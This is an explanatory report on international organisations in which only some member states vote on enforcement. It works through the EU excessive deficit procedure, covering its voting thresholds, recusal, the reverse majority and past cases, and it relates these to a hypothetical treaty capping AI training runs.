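# International oversight bodies in which only some member states vote on enforcement

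## What it means to be bound by a decision without voting on it

Some international organisations let only part of their membership vote on whether a member state has broken a rule and on what should happen next. Suppose a state has joined a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs, and a council of fifteen other members suspects that a run at one of the state's data centres went over the cap. The council votes to send inspectors and gives the state three days to let them in. The state has no seat on the council and so had no vote on the order, but it is legally bound to obey it.

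No such treaty exists for AI, but versions of the arrangement operate in the European Union, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The council's vote is an enforcement decision, meaning a decision that a state has broken a rule or a decision about the consequences, such as an inspection, an order, a fine, a sanction or the loss of a right. A voting party is a state that is bound by the rules and votes on the decision. A non-voting party is bound by the same rules but has no vote on the decision. The state concerned is the one whose conduct is at issue. These labels apply to a particular decision, so the same state can be a voting party in one decision and the state concerned in another.

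### Four powers in different hands

The council in the example holds only part of the power over the state, and somebody else wrote the cap. A treaty can give each of four powers to a different set of states: making the rule, finding a breach (here, that the run exceeded the cap), choosing the consequence, and carrying it out by sending inspectors, withholding money or stopping shipments of chips.

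In nuclear inspection, for example, states make the rules by treaty. The IAEA's inspectors report to a Board of Governors of 35 states. If the Board believes a country is in breach, it can take the matter to the UN Security Council. The research group Forethought points out in *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) that the agency itself cannot punish anyone. If the Security Council orders sanctions, governments apply them.

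At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel of adjudicators decides whether a member has breached the rules, and its ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. This is an extreme case of a reverse majority, a rule under which a measure stands unless a stated majority votes against it. The losing state has a vote, but it can block the ruling only if every other member, including the state that won, also agrees to reject it.

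A complaint that a state "has no vote" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the power in question. The state with the data centre probably helped to negotiate the cap. It may accept other states finding a breach if that only involves reading a measurement, but object strongly to their choosing the penalty. Of these powers, councils most often lack the power to carry out decisions. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, by Maggi and Morelli, models voting on the premise that no outside enforcer can make a sovereign country follow a collective decision. On that premise, an order to admit inspectors works only if the state concerned is willing to obey it or other states are willing to penalise refusal.

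### Where the duty comes from

A state's duty to admit inspectors comes from the consent it gave when it joined. Under Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party, without its consent. Article 35 is stricter about duties: the parties must intend to create one, and the third state must accept it expressly and in writing. For rights, Article 36 presumes the third state's assent. *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, a legal commentary on the Convention, traces the Article 34 rule to the sovereignty and independence of states and adds that it is not absolute. One qualification is Article 38, under which a treaty rule can become binding on third states as customary international law.

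A state that ratifies a treaty accepts the duties written in it. If the treaty also sets up a procedure for making binding decisions, the state promises to carry out whatever that procedure produces, such as an order to admit inspectors to a particular building. This concedes a good deal, because the state is consenting to decisions that nobody has yet taken. Changes to the treaty's text normally need fresh consent. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless the treaty provides otherwise, every party may take part in negotiating an amendment, and the amendment does not bind a party that stays out of it. A council can apply the existing text without fresh consent, even when the practical effect on the state is larger than that of an amendment.

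It is disputed how far a state's consent extends when the state gives it only once, on joining. One view is that it covers later decisions because the state knew the procedure, took the benefits of membership and could have stayed out. The opposing view is that the council's membership and the subject both change (quickly, in the case of AI), so a government may be held to interpretations of the treaty that its predecessors would have refused to sign. Much depends on whether the state can leave. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can withdraw only as the treaty provides or with the agreement of all the other parties, so a treaty with no exit clause can be hard to leave.

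States seem more likely to include an exit clause when they found an organisation that can bind them without their consent. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, compared voting rules with exit clauses in 264 organisations created between 1944 and 2014. Of the 94 that decide by unanimity, 39 (41 per cent) have an exit clause, compared with 57 per cent of the 122 with majority voting and 77 per cent of the 48 with weighted voting, where some states have more votes than others. They interpret the clause as insurance, which weak states demand when they cannot block a decision. The gap remains after controlling for size, subject and differences in power among the members, though missing data limit that test to 171 organisations. Because founders settle the voting rule and the exit clause in one negotiation, the gap does not show that one causes the other, and the paper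 does not claim that it does.

A right to exit makes enforcement harder, because a state under suspicion can leave. As Daßler and colleagues describe, the International Criminal Court requires a year's notice and lets cases already under way continue after the state has left. Without similar rules, the state with the data centre could respond to the inspection order by withdrawing.

### Pressure without obligation

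A state that never joined the treaty has no obligation to the council. It might open the data centre anyway, because the members buy its exports or sell it chips. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for global AI bodies, describe how national measures already affect other countries through export controls at chokepoints in the chip supply chain and through the "Brussels Effect", in which rules made for one large market shape conduct outside it. An outsider that gives in to such pressure can change its mind later without breaching the treaty, whereas a party that refuses an order is in breach and gives the other parties legal grounds to respond.

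States can also consent under pressure. When the WTO replaced the older GATT trade agreement in 1995, the major trading powers left GATT and joined the WTO, and any country that wanted to keep its trading terms with them had to follow. Forethought reports that some countries complained of coercion but joined anyway. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if one side procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter, but it does not mention lost trade. As far as that article goes, a state that joins because staying out would ruin its industry has consented like any other, and is then bound as a full party by whatever the voting states decide. Outsiders and non-voting parties therefore have sharply different legal positions, though they may differ little in how much freedom they have.

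### Ways of restricting the vote

Posner, in *Voting rules in international organizations*, calls the variety of voting rules in these bodies bewildering. Only a few kinds of voting restriction matter for enforcement, and many bodies combine several of them.

- Only states under the same discipline vote: when the European Union judges the budget deficit of a country that uses the euro, only the other euro countries decide.
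- The state concerned may not vote on its own case, a rule known as recusal: a European Union government has no say on whether to suspend its own membership rights.
- An elected or permanent council votes for everyone: 35 states on the IAEA's Board decide for the whole agency.
- Associated states have a voice but no vote: Norway applies European Union single-market law and sends experts to discuss drafts, but does not vote on the result.
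- Votes are weighted, usually by money or economic size: the United States alone can block IMF decisions that need 85 per cent of the votes.
- A state loses its vote as a penalty: the European Union can suspend a member's vote for a serious and persistent breach of the Union's founding values.

Recusal takes away a state's vote in one case but lets it vote in all the others. A council restricts voting much more, since most members cannot vote on any case unless they win a seat. The rule that only states under the same discipline may vote is meant to shape incentives by making states that judge others liable to the same judgment.

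Weighted voting is a borderline case because every state has a vote, but some votes may count for very little. In ITER, the international fusion project, Europe has 45.6 per cent of the votes and six other members have 9.1 per cent each. ITER requires unanimity for many important matters. Under a simple majority of the weighted votes, however, Europe would need the support of only one other member to win, so any of the six could vote and still lose repeatedly.

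### Losing the vote but keeping the duties

When a state's vote can be suspended as a penalty, the procedure has to be hard to abuse. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union sets out the steps, and Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) sets out how votes are counted. In a Union of 27, the state concerned is not counted, which leaves 26.

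| Decision | Who takes it | Majority | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a clear risk of a serious breach | Council (ministers) | Four fifths of the states | 21 of 26 |
| A serious and persistent breach exists | European Council (heads of state or government) | Unanimity; abstentions do not block | No vote against among 26 |
| Suspend certain rights, including the vote | Council (ministers) | 72 per cent of states with 65 per cent of their population | 19 of 26, if populous enough |

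The European Parliament must consent to a finding of either a risk of a breach or an actual breach, by two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. The Union can find an actual breach without first declaring a risk of one, but it must find an actual breach before it can suspend any of a member state's rights.

Article 7 separates finding a breach from choosing the consequence. The finding is harder, because a single friendly government can block it. Only the state concerned must recuse itself, so two governments under suspicion at the same time can each vote against the finding in the other's case. The bar is this high because a suspended state must still obey European Union law, including laws that the Council passes after the suspension, and the Council counts its majorities among the remaining states only. For an ordinary law proposed by the European Commission, the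 Union's executive, that means 55 per cent of the 26, or 15 states, with 65 per cent of their population. The state can hardly object that it never agreed to this, since it signed a treaty containing Article 7, but its citizens live under new laws on which their government had no vote in the Council.

### From unanimity to majorities, and partly back

Early international organisations decided by unanimity, so no state could be outvoted, on the view that imposing a decision on an unwilling state violated its sovereignty. Forethought reports that the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were the first to depart from this rule. Their remits were narrow, unanimity was impractical, and their delegates were often experts who minded losing a vote less than diplomats did. After the First World War, the International Labour Organization adopted majority voting, and organisations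 that managed trade in a single commodity began to weight votes by imports and exports. The League of Nations mostly kept unanimity. Legal scholars cited by Lockwood Payton (2010) in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* say the League's failures did much to discredit the rule.

This changed in 1944 and 1945, when the founders of the IMF and the World Bank weighted votes by economic contribution and most of the new United Nations system adopted majority voting, with vetoes for five permanent members of the Security Council. At the San Francisco conference, the Philippine delegate, Carlos Romulo, defended the vetoes by arguing that with one vote per state, an Icelander would count for as much as 1,120 Americans or 3,600 Chinese. Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, who led the UN's cultural agency UNESCO, later gave the standard reply that states, not people, vote in these assemblies, and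 that states are equal in law. Lockwood Payton points out that Romulo's reasoning from population would have given India, Indonesia and Brazil more say than Britain or France, which they did not get.

According to a Forethought note, about 45 per cent of international organisations in the years after 1945 used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. Its author describes the note as rough and drew much of it from conversations with language models, but these figures come from *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015), which coded the voting rules of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Daßler and colleagues extended that data to 2014, and their counts (122 majority, 94 unanimity, 48 weighted) give similar shares of 46, 36 and 18 per cent.

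Forethought's history stops around 1980, because its main source does. Using data that cover a longer period, Blake and Payton find that few new organisations have chosen weighted voting since the late 1970s, and that unanimity has become more likely relative to majority voting over time, other things being equal. Unanimity protects each state but slows decisions, and many founders still accept that trade-off.

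The data also omit smaller councils and recusal rules, which is where restricted voting occurs. Blake and Payton record only one rule per organisation, the one its founders chose for the ordinary business of its highest body, and that body almost always seats every member. The extended data count the WTO as a majority organisation, although its members work by consensus and its dispute rulings stand unless everyone rejects them. Nobody can tell from these shares how many organisations restrict the vote on enforcement.

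States often decide without voting, even where the written rules provide for a vote. About three quarters of UN General Assembly resolutions pass without one, and the chair of the IMF's board normally sums up "the sense of the meeting" instead of calling a vote. Lockwood Payton argues that states still bargain with a possible vote in mind, since each knows who would win. A non-voting party can speak in these negotiations, but it has no vote to count toward that expected result.

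### What a body for frontier AI would decide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the development of their successors. Maas and Villalobos sort the proposed international bodies into seven models, some of which, such as a scientific panel, would need no enforcement votes. A body that enforces standards or restrictions would need many. Its voters would have to decide which systems and data centres fall under the rules, whether a suspicion is strong enough for an inspection at short notice, whether a training run broke a limit, whether to order a halt or cut off chips, and later whether to lift the measure. Maas and Villalobos leave open whether such votes should be decided by consensus or simple majority. Forethought collects reasons to expect harder cases than the nuclear ones: AI systems are opaque, auditors lack clear standards to test them against,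 and private companies lead the work. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count material, but a finding against an AI developer would rest more on judgment, so it would matter a great deal who makes it. The governments best able to interpret the evidence would often be those whose companies run the largest data centres, so barring the state concerned from voting could also remove one of the few voters able to follow the technical case.

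## The European Union's deficit procedure: who votes and who can be fined

The European Union uses the stepwise excessive deficit procedure against member states whose governments borrow too much. It combines two of the voting restrictions listed above: recusal and, in cases against euro countries, a vote confined to the other euro countries. All 27 member states must observe the same two limits, but the Union can fine only those that use the euro.

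According to *Excessive deficit procedure*, an official guide from the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote, a government's annual deficit should not exceed 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and its total debt should not exceed 60 per cent. Article 126 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU) allows exceptions to both limits. A deficit above 3 per cent is acceptable if it has fallen substantially and continuously and has come close to the limit, or if the excess is exceptional and temporary and the deficit stays close to the limit. Debt above 60 per cent is acceptable if it is shrinking fast enough. The Council makes an overall assessment, so a state can be over a limit without having an excessive deficit.

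The limits are in a protocol attached to the treaty. The Council can replace that protocol only by unanimity, so every government, with or without the euro, can veto changes to the limits. Voting is restricted only when the Council applies the limits to a particular state.

### From the Commission's report to a fine

Every step starts with the European Commission. If a state exceeds a limit, the Commission writes a report, and an advisory committee of finance officials has two weeks to give an opinion on it. If the Commission still considers the deficit excessive, it informs the state and proposes that the Council make a formal finding. The Council cannot open a case on its own initiative.

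Each Council decision needs a qualified majority, which here means at least 55 per cent of the states entitled to vote, representing at least 65 per cent of those states' combined population. Bulgaria became the 21st euro state in January 2026. Six EU members remain outside the euro: Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden. The table shows how many governments vote at each step.

| Step, with paragraph of Article 126 | Voters if the state uses the euro | Voters if it does not | Effect on the state |
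|---|---|---|---|
| Commission report and opinion (3–5) | None | None | No duty yet |
| Finding of an excessive deficit (6) | 20 | 26 | Establishes the breach |
| Recommendation (7) | 20 | 26 | Sets a deadline and a spending path |
| Finding of no effective action (8) | 20 | 26 | Lets the Council publish its recommendation |
| Notice (9) | 20 | Not available | Orders the state to cut its deficit |
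| Sanctions (11) | 20 | Not available | A fine or other measures |
| Lifting of earlier decisions (12) | 20 | 26 | Ends some or all of the above |

*Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), last amended in 2024, sets the deadlines. The Council of the European Union normally decides whether a deficit is excessive within four months of the date governments report their figures, and it issues its recommendation at the same time. The state then has up to six months to take effective action, or three if the situation is serious. In January 2025, for example, the Council recommended that France end its excessive deficit by 2029 and limit growth in net government spending to 0.8 per cent in 2025 and 1.1 or 1.2 per cent in each later year.

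In EU law a recommendation is not binding, but a euro state that ignores one moves closer to receiving a binding order. If the Council finds that the state has taken no effective action, the Council has two months to decide whether to issue a notice, a binding decision that requires specified measures by a deadline. If the state disobeys the notice, the Council has four more months to impose sanctions. The regulation allows about 16 months for the whole sequence, not counting any time during which the state complies.

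Article 126(11) lists four possible sanctions. The Council can make the state publish extra information before it issues bonds, invite the European Investment Bank to reconsider lending to it, require a deposit that earns no interest, or impose a fine. Under Regulation 1467/97, the sanction is normally a fine, to which the Council can add the other measures.

The Council must act four times to impose a fine: the finding of an excessive deficit with its recommendation, the finding of no effective action, the notice and the sanction. A failed vote on any of them stops the case. The Commission and other member states cannot bypass the Council by going to court, because Article 126(10) rules out the usual lawsuits over any step up to and including the notice. The regulation puts some pressure on ministers, who should as a rule follow the Commission or explain publicly why they have not.

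The Council ends a case by lifting its decisions, which takes the same qualified majority and a recommendation from the Commission. It does so only once the deficit is below 3 per cent and the Commission expects it to stay there through the following year. A minority large enough to block a fine could also stop the Council from closing the procedure.

### Who has no vote, and who faces no fine

Two articles of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* limit who can vote. Under Article 126(13), the Council disregards the vote of the state concerned at every step. Article 139 covers states that have not adopted the euro, which it calls member states with a derogation. (Denmark has a separate exemption with the same effect.) Article 139(4) suspends their votes in all excessive deficit cases against euro states, and Article 139(2) exempts the non-euro states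 from the notice and the sanctions.

The suspension applies only to states outside the euro. Poland has no vote in a case against France, but all 26 other governments vote in a case against Poland, 21 of them from the euro area. Those 21 represent 86.5 per cent of the population of the voting states, so they could carry the decision even if the other five voted against it.

Poland, however, has much less to fear from an adverse decision. France and the six member states outside the euro, including Poland, have no vote in a case against France. The Council could not fine any of those six even in a case of their own.

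Romania has had an open procedure since April 2020. In June 2025 the Council decided that Romania had taken no effective action. If Romania used the euro, the Council would then have had to consider giving it notice. Because it does not, the Council issued a revised recommendation the following month, with 2030 as the new deadline. Bulgaria joined the euro in January 2026, and on 10 July 2026 the Council opened a procedure against it over a projected deficit of 4.1 per cent of GDP. A year earlier, all 26 other member states would have voted on Bulgaria's case, and it could not have been fined. Now only the 20 other euro countries vote, they can take the case as far as sanctions, and Bulgaria can vote on their cases.

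Under these rules, a government votes only on steps that the Council could also take against it, but it does not get a vote on every such step. Poland, for example, can be the subject of a finding under Article 126(6) but has no vote on such a finding against France, probably because a finding can lead to a fine for France but not for Poland.

Some of the law-making also limits voting to the states that the rules will bind. Article 136, in the European Union's *Provisions specific to Member States whose currency is the euro*, lets the Council adopt extra budget discipline for euro states alone, and only ministers from those states vote on it. The argument is that states sharing a currency have the most to lose from each other's borrowing. Seng and Biesenbender (2012), in *Reforming the Stability and Growth Pact in Times of Crisis*, see a weakness in letting states under the same discipline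 judge each other, because a government that may later face enforcement itself has less reason to insist on strict enforcement against others.

When a euro-area state is fined, it is the only party bound without a vote, and it votes in every other euro-area case. The procedure is therefore only a partial precedent for an AI council that sends orders to states with no seat. The European Central Bank's supervision of banks in some non-euro countries comes closer to binding states that have no vote.

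### A case against France, counted vote by vote

Suppose the Commission recommends that the Council fine France under Article 126(11). France has been under the deficit procedure since July 2024, but the fine is hypothetical.

The Council fixes the population figures for its votes once a year, using data from Eurostat, the Union's statistical office. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427 amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025) sets the figures for 2026 and lists Italy's population as 59.6 million. Newer Eurostat figures differ slightly, with Italy at 58.9 million in Euronews' *Where is the EU's population growing the most* (2026), but the Council's figures apply to votes for the rest of the year.

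On that list the 21 euro states have 358.6 million people. Taking out France leaves 20 voters with 290.0 million. The fine has to pass two tests:

- States: 55 per cent of 20 is 11, so 11 governments must vote in favour.
- Population: 65 per cent of 290.0 million is 188.5 million, so the governments in favour must represent at least that many people.

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because both tests count only support.

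To block the fine, governments must together represent more than 35 per cent of the population, or 101.5 million people. Article 238(3)(a) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* also requires one more government than the smallest number that can exceed that share. Germany and Italy have 143.1 million people between them, so the smallest number is two and a blocking group needs three. If only Germany and Italy oppose the fine, the other 18 governments win the vote, although they represent just 50.6 per cent of the population.

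The smallest blocking group is thus three states with more than 35 per cent of the population. Germany, Italy and Malta could block a decision, as could Italy, Spain and Malta, with 37.7 per cent. The minimum is three whichever euro state is subject to the procedure, because the two largest remaining states always have more than 35 per cent together and no state has that much alone. Ten small states can also block a decision by withholding support, because only ten are then left to vote in favour. The ten smallest have 8.7 per cent of the population.

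Blocking is easier because the six non-euro states cannot vote. Italy and Spain can block with any third euro-area state. If the non-euro states also voted on France, there would be 26 voters representing 383.5 million people. Italy and Spain could not then block even with the Netherlands, because the three would have only 33.1 per cent of that population.

Several of the states voting on a fine against France would be under the deficit procedure themselves. On 10 July 2026 the Council listed ten open procedures, seven of them against euro states: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, France, Italy and Slovakia. The six besides France have 33.9 per cent of the population of the twenty voters, slightly too little to block the fine. Adding Croatia would bring them to 35.2 per cent, which would be enough. The six governments have an obvious reason to be lenient, though being under the procedure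 does not oblige them to be.

### Making a fine stand unless states reject it

After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the Union tried to make such blocking harder. In 2011 it adopted six laws known as the six-pack. According to *The Reverse Majority Voting under the 'Six Pack'* (2014), a legal analysis of the change, the legislators knew that the Stability and Growth Pact, the Union's framework of budget rules, had a weak record and that the underlying treaty provisions had design faults. One of the six laws, *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011), introduced a reverse majority for certain sanctions on euro states.

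The Commission recommends a sanction, and the Council adopts it automatically unless a qualified majority votes to reject it within ten days. A qualified majority can also amend the recommendation, for instance to reduce the amount. Opponents therefore need a large majority to block a sanction, but not the unanimity that the World Trade Organization requires.

The regulation created three sanctions of this type, each equal to 0.2 per cent of the state's GDP in the previous year:

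- a deposit that earns interest, for a state that has strayed from its budget plans and ignored a warning, even if its deficit is still below 3 per cent;
- a deposit that earns no interest, once the Council has found an excessive deficit, if the state has already paid the first deposit or its conduct is particularly serious;
- a fine, once the Council has decided under Article 126(8) that the state has taken no effective action.

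Rejection requires a larger majority than Article 126 does. Article 238(3) generally requires 72 per cent of the participating states when the Council is not acting on a Commission proposal. Most steps of the deficit procedure start from a Commission recommendation, which is a different legal instrument, but Article 126(13) expressly sets the threshold for those steps at 55 per cent. For rejection, Regulation 1173/2011 sets it at 72 per cent. In the French case, that means 15 of the 20 voting states, which must also represent 65 per cent of the population.

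| Fining France in 2026 | Ordinary majority | Reverse majority |
|---|---|---|
| What the vote must show | 11 states with 188.5 million people in favour | 15 states with 188.5 million people against |
| Smallest group that can stop the fine | 3 states with over 35% of the population | 15 states with at least 65% of the population |
| Smallest group that can secure the fine | 11 states with at least 65% of the population | 2 states with over 35% of the population |
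| Effect of abstaining | Counts against the fine | Helps the fine |

Two states are enough to keep the fine in place because the 72 per cent majority rule, unlike the 55 per cent rule, does not require a blocking group to include an extra member. Germany and the Netherlands together have 35.07 per cent of the population. If they support the Commission, the other 18 governments fall about 198,000 people short of the number needed to reject the fine. Any six governments could also keep it in place by abstaining, since the remaining 14 would be too few to reject it. Even the six smallest euro states could do this, although they have only 2.6 per cent of the population.

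Seng and Biesenbender made a similar comparison for the 17 euro states of 2011, using the vote weights then in force. They first assumed that larger states were more opposed to sanctions. In a case against Germany, France and Italy could then block a fine by themselves under the old rule, but under the reverse majority the eight largest remaining states had to combine to block one. Seng and Biesenbender next estimated governments' actual positions from their debt and deficits, borrowing costs, the future cost of ageing, past violations and the Commission's assessments of their budgets. In a case against Greece, the change of rule moved the deciding vote from Spain to Austria, whose estimated position was much closer to strict enforcement.

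These scores are guesses about how finance ministers would vote, because the Council did not publish votes on the Pact. The model also assumes that the Commission always takes the strictest position. A reverse majority strengthens any Commission recommendation, and under Regulation 1173/2011 the Commission can recommend a smaller fine or none, as it did for Spain and Portugal in 2016. Seikel (2016) argues that the apparently technical change to a reverse majority shifts the balance between the Commission and the member states, and with it the balance between market liberalisation and social regulation in the Union.

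There is also a legal objection. Article 126 gives the Council the power to decide, with a majority in favour, so ordinary legislation arguably cannot let the Commission in effect decide when ministers stay silent. But the regulation creates additional sanctions for the euro area and does not claim to alter the voting rule for fines under Article 126(11), and the Council keeps the power to reject or amend. The strength of the objection depends largely on whether a power to reject within ten days, by 15 votes out of 20, is still a power to decide.

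The reverse majority is also limited in practice because it applies only after the Council has taken an ordinary vote. Before the Commission can recommend the 0.2 per cent fine on France, the Council must decide under Article 126(8) that France has taken no effective action. Three large-enough states can block that decision, and they would then not need the 15 votes to reject the fine. In 2003 France and Germany gathered enough support to stop the Commission at this stage and the one after it.

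The regulation also lets the Council fine a euro state up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for misreporting its deficit or debt figures deliberately or through serious negligence. The reverse majority does not apply here, so the 72 per cent threshold must be met to impose the fine rather than to block it, which means 15 of the 20 other states must vote in favour. The Commission must hear the state before proposing the fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

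### The promise in the Fiscal Compact

In March 2012, 25 governments signed the *Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance in the Economic and Monetary Union*, whose budget provisions are known as the Fiscal Compact. Under Article 7, euro states "commit to supporting" the Commission's proposals and recommendations when the Commission considers another euro state in breach of the deficit limit. The commitment does not apply if a qualified majority of euro states, excluding the state concerned, opposes the Commission's proposal. This applies the idea of a reverse majority to earlier steps in the procedure, including the decision under Article 126(8).

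In the French case, the governments would count the Commission's opponents before the Council meets. The Compact leaves the required percentages to be set by analogy with the Union's treaties. If the analogy is with Article 126, opponents need 11 of the 20 other euro states, with 65 per cent of the population, to release everyone from the promise to vote with the Commission. Otherwise, all 20 should vote with it, including those that disagree.

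Article 7 of the Fiscal Compact is a promise about how ministers will vote, and it does not change how the Council counts votes. If Germany, Italy and Malta break the promise and vote against the Commission, their votes still count under Article 126 and the measure fails. Other governments can accuse them of breaking the Compact, which is a treaty, but cannot treat the measure as adopted. Under Article 2, the Compact applies only so far as it is compatible with EU law, and Article 7 requires full respect for the procedures in the Union's treaties.

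The Compact also provides no ready way to enforce Article 7 in court. Article 8 lets one party take another to the Court of Justice, and allows penalties of up to 0.1 per cent of GDP, but only over the duty to write a balanced-budget rule into national law. Article 7 also covers only breaches of the 3 per cent deficit limit, while Article 4 leaves debt cases to the ordinary procedure.

For France in 2026, three governments can legally stop the case before any fine is imposed, but governments have promised in the Compact not to do so unless at least eight more agree. How well this promise protects the Commission depends on how much governments mind being seen to break it.

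### What the 2024 reform changed

The reform that took effect on 30 April 2024 changed how the Union judges a breach and how large the fines can be. It did not amend the treaty articles, so the voting exclusions and the 55 and 65 per cent tests stayed the same. The amended Regulation 1467/97 contains no voting rules of its own.

The debt test now depends on a spending path that the Council sets for each state. A state with debt above 60 per cent of GDP passes if it keeps to its path. The Commission must write a report on such a state if its spending deviates from the path by more than 0.3 per cent of GDP in a year or 0.6 per cent cumulatively, unless its budget is close to balance or in surplus. The Commission and the Council must also weigh factors such as increased defence investment. The Council therefore helps to set the standard for each state and to decide whether the state has met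 it.

The fine under Article 126(11) now starts smaller but can build up. Before the reform, it had a fixed part of 0.2 per cent of GDP plus a variable part. Now it is at most 0.05 per cent of GDP for each six months and continues until the Council judges that the state has taken effective action. For an economy of €3 trillion, about the size of France's, the maximum is €1.5 billion every six months. At that rate, the total takes two years to reach the old fixed part. The Council must review the case every six months and increase the sanctions if the state still has not complied. Ministers may find the smaller first payment easier to vote for, although the three-state block is still available.

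The current status of the reverse majority is less clear. The interest-bearing deposit in Regulation 1173/2011 depends on a decision under Regulation 1466/97, which the reform repealed, so it is uncertain whether anything can still trigger the deposit. The 2011 regulation set the fine at 0.2 per cent of GDP, four times the new half-yearly maximum. The Council's guide gives only the new amount and describes only the ordinary majority, under which a fine needs the votes of 11 of the 20 other euro states.

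## What the deficit procedure's voting rules achieved

The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026) reported on 24 November that no government had paid a fine for an excessive deficit in the almost 28 years since the euro began. That same day, the Commission took the first step towards fining Bulgaria. The Union had come close to sanctions in 2003, when ministers refused to follow the Commission, and again in 2016, when ministers followed it but the Commission then recommended a fine of zero.

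### The vote on France and Germany in 2003

The Council found excessive deficits in Germany in January 2003 and in France that June, and told both countries to bring their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP by 2004. By the autumn, forecasts showed that both would miss the deadline. The Commission recommended that the Council find each country's measures inadequate and issue each a notice, the binding order that precedes sanctions. The terms were fairly mild, giving both countries an extra year, until 2005, if they cut their underlying deficits in 2004, France by 1 per cent of GDP and Germany by 0.8 per cent.

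On 25 November 2003 neither step won enough votes in either case. The euro-area ministers instead adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold ("in abeyance") and recorded each country's promise to make cuts only about 0.2 per cent of GDP smaller than the Commission wanted. The important difference was legal, because a state could be fined for disobeying a notice but not for breaking a promise.

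Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain voted against the conclusions. States had weighted votes at the time, from 2 for Luxembourg to 10 for the largest, and a decision needed two thirds of the total, excluding the votes of the state concerned. The other 11 euro states had 60 votes, so 40 were required. The four opponents had 20, and the conclusions passed with exactly 40. France and Germany each helped to protect the other with 10 of those votes.

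The Commission sued, and the Court of Justice ruled in July 2004 in Case C-27/04, *Commission v Council*. It refused to review the failed votes, because when the Council does not reach a majority there is no decision to annul and the procedure stops. But it annulled the Council's conclusions insofar as they suspended the procedures and changed what the Council had earlier told the two countries to do. The Council could change those instructions only on a new recommendation from the Commission, and by the vote that the treaty prescribes for recommendations. States outside the euro also took part in that vote, but only euro states had voted on the conclusions. Ministers could therefore protect another member state by withholding votes, but they could not create a more lenient procedure for it or exclude states entitled to vote.

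### How the failure led to the reverse majority

The first response, a reform in 2005, loosened the rules by giving governments more grounds for longer deadlines, but left the voting unchanged. In October 2009, a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5 per cent of GDP, not the 3.7 per cent its predecessor had reported. The debt crisis that followed made other euro states liable, through rescue loans, for budgets they had failed to police.

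The reverse majority of 2011 came out of that crisis. In the preamble to their regulation on sanctions, the European Union's legislators referred to "mistakes made during the first decade" of the currency union. They concluded that the Council's role in decisions on sanctions "should be limited" and that the Commission should have a stronger role in surveillance. This implied that in 2003 the Commission had been willing to enforce the rules and the voting ministers had stopped it. If so, sanctions should have followed once ministers could no longer block them so easily.

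### Who set the fines on Spain and Portugal at zero

The first real test came in July 2016, when the Council found, on the Commission's recommendation, that neither Spain nor Portugal had taken effective action against its deficit. Under the 2011 regulation the Commission then had 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP, roughly €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. Both governments used their right to ask for a reduction. On 27 July the Commission recommended cancelling the fines, citing the countries' reforms, their difficult economic circumstances and their promises to comply. In August the Council set both fines at zero.

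Accounts differ over who was responsible. In a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国*, Li (2026) attributes the choice to the Commission. The Council formally made the decision, but Li's account is closer to what happened, because ministers who wanted the money paid would have needed a qualified majority of the other euro states to amend the Commission's proposal.

Governments may still have influenced the proposal before they could vote on it. Newspapers reported at the time that Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister and a well-known advocate of strict budgets, had telephoned commissioners to argue against fines.

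The European Commission has since conceded much of this. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites a 2020 staff review, which found that both the Commission and the Council had been reluctant to impose sanctions. Reverse majority voting had given the Commission a larger role, but the Commission had refrained from proposing financial sanctions.

### The fines that the Council did impose

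The Council has imposed two fines under the same 2011 regulation, both for misreported figures. In July 2015 it fined Spain €18.93 million because authorities in the Valencia region had left health spending out of their accounts. In May 2018 it fined Austria €26.82 million because the province of Salzburg had misreported its debt. Spain challenged its fine in the Court of Justice and lost in 2017.

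Each fine needed the votes of at least 13 of the 18 other euro states, a harder test than a deficit fine faces under the reverse majority rule. Finance ministers, who also vote on deficit fines, can therefore punish a colleague's government. But these cases were easier for several reasons. A regional government had caused each breach, so the national minister faced little personal blame. Investigators could establish the facts from records, without forecasts or judgements about economic policy. The fines were also small. The deficit fine that Spain escaped in 2016 would have been more than a hundred times the one it paid over Valencia. Finally, few ministers can have expected to be next, so they had little reason to be lenient towards Spain or Austria.

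### Ten open procedures and one proposed fine

The Union suspended normal enforcement from 2020 to 2023 because of the pandemic. In July 2024 the Council opened seven procedures at once (IEU Monitoring, 2024) and kept open an older one against Romania. Of those eight, only Malta's had closed by November 2026. Since July 2024 the Council has also opened procedures against Austria, Finland and Bulgaria.

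The table combines dates and spending paths published by the Council of the European Union with the Commission's assessment of 24 November 2026, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*.

| State | Uses the euro | Procedure opened | Spending path runs to | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
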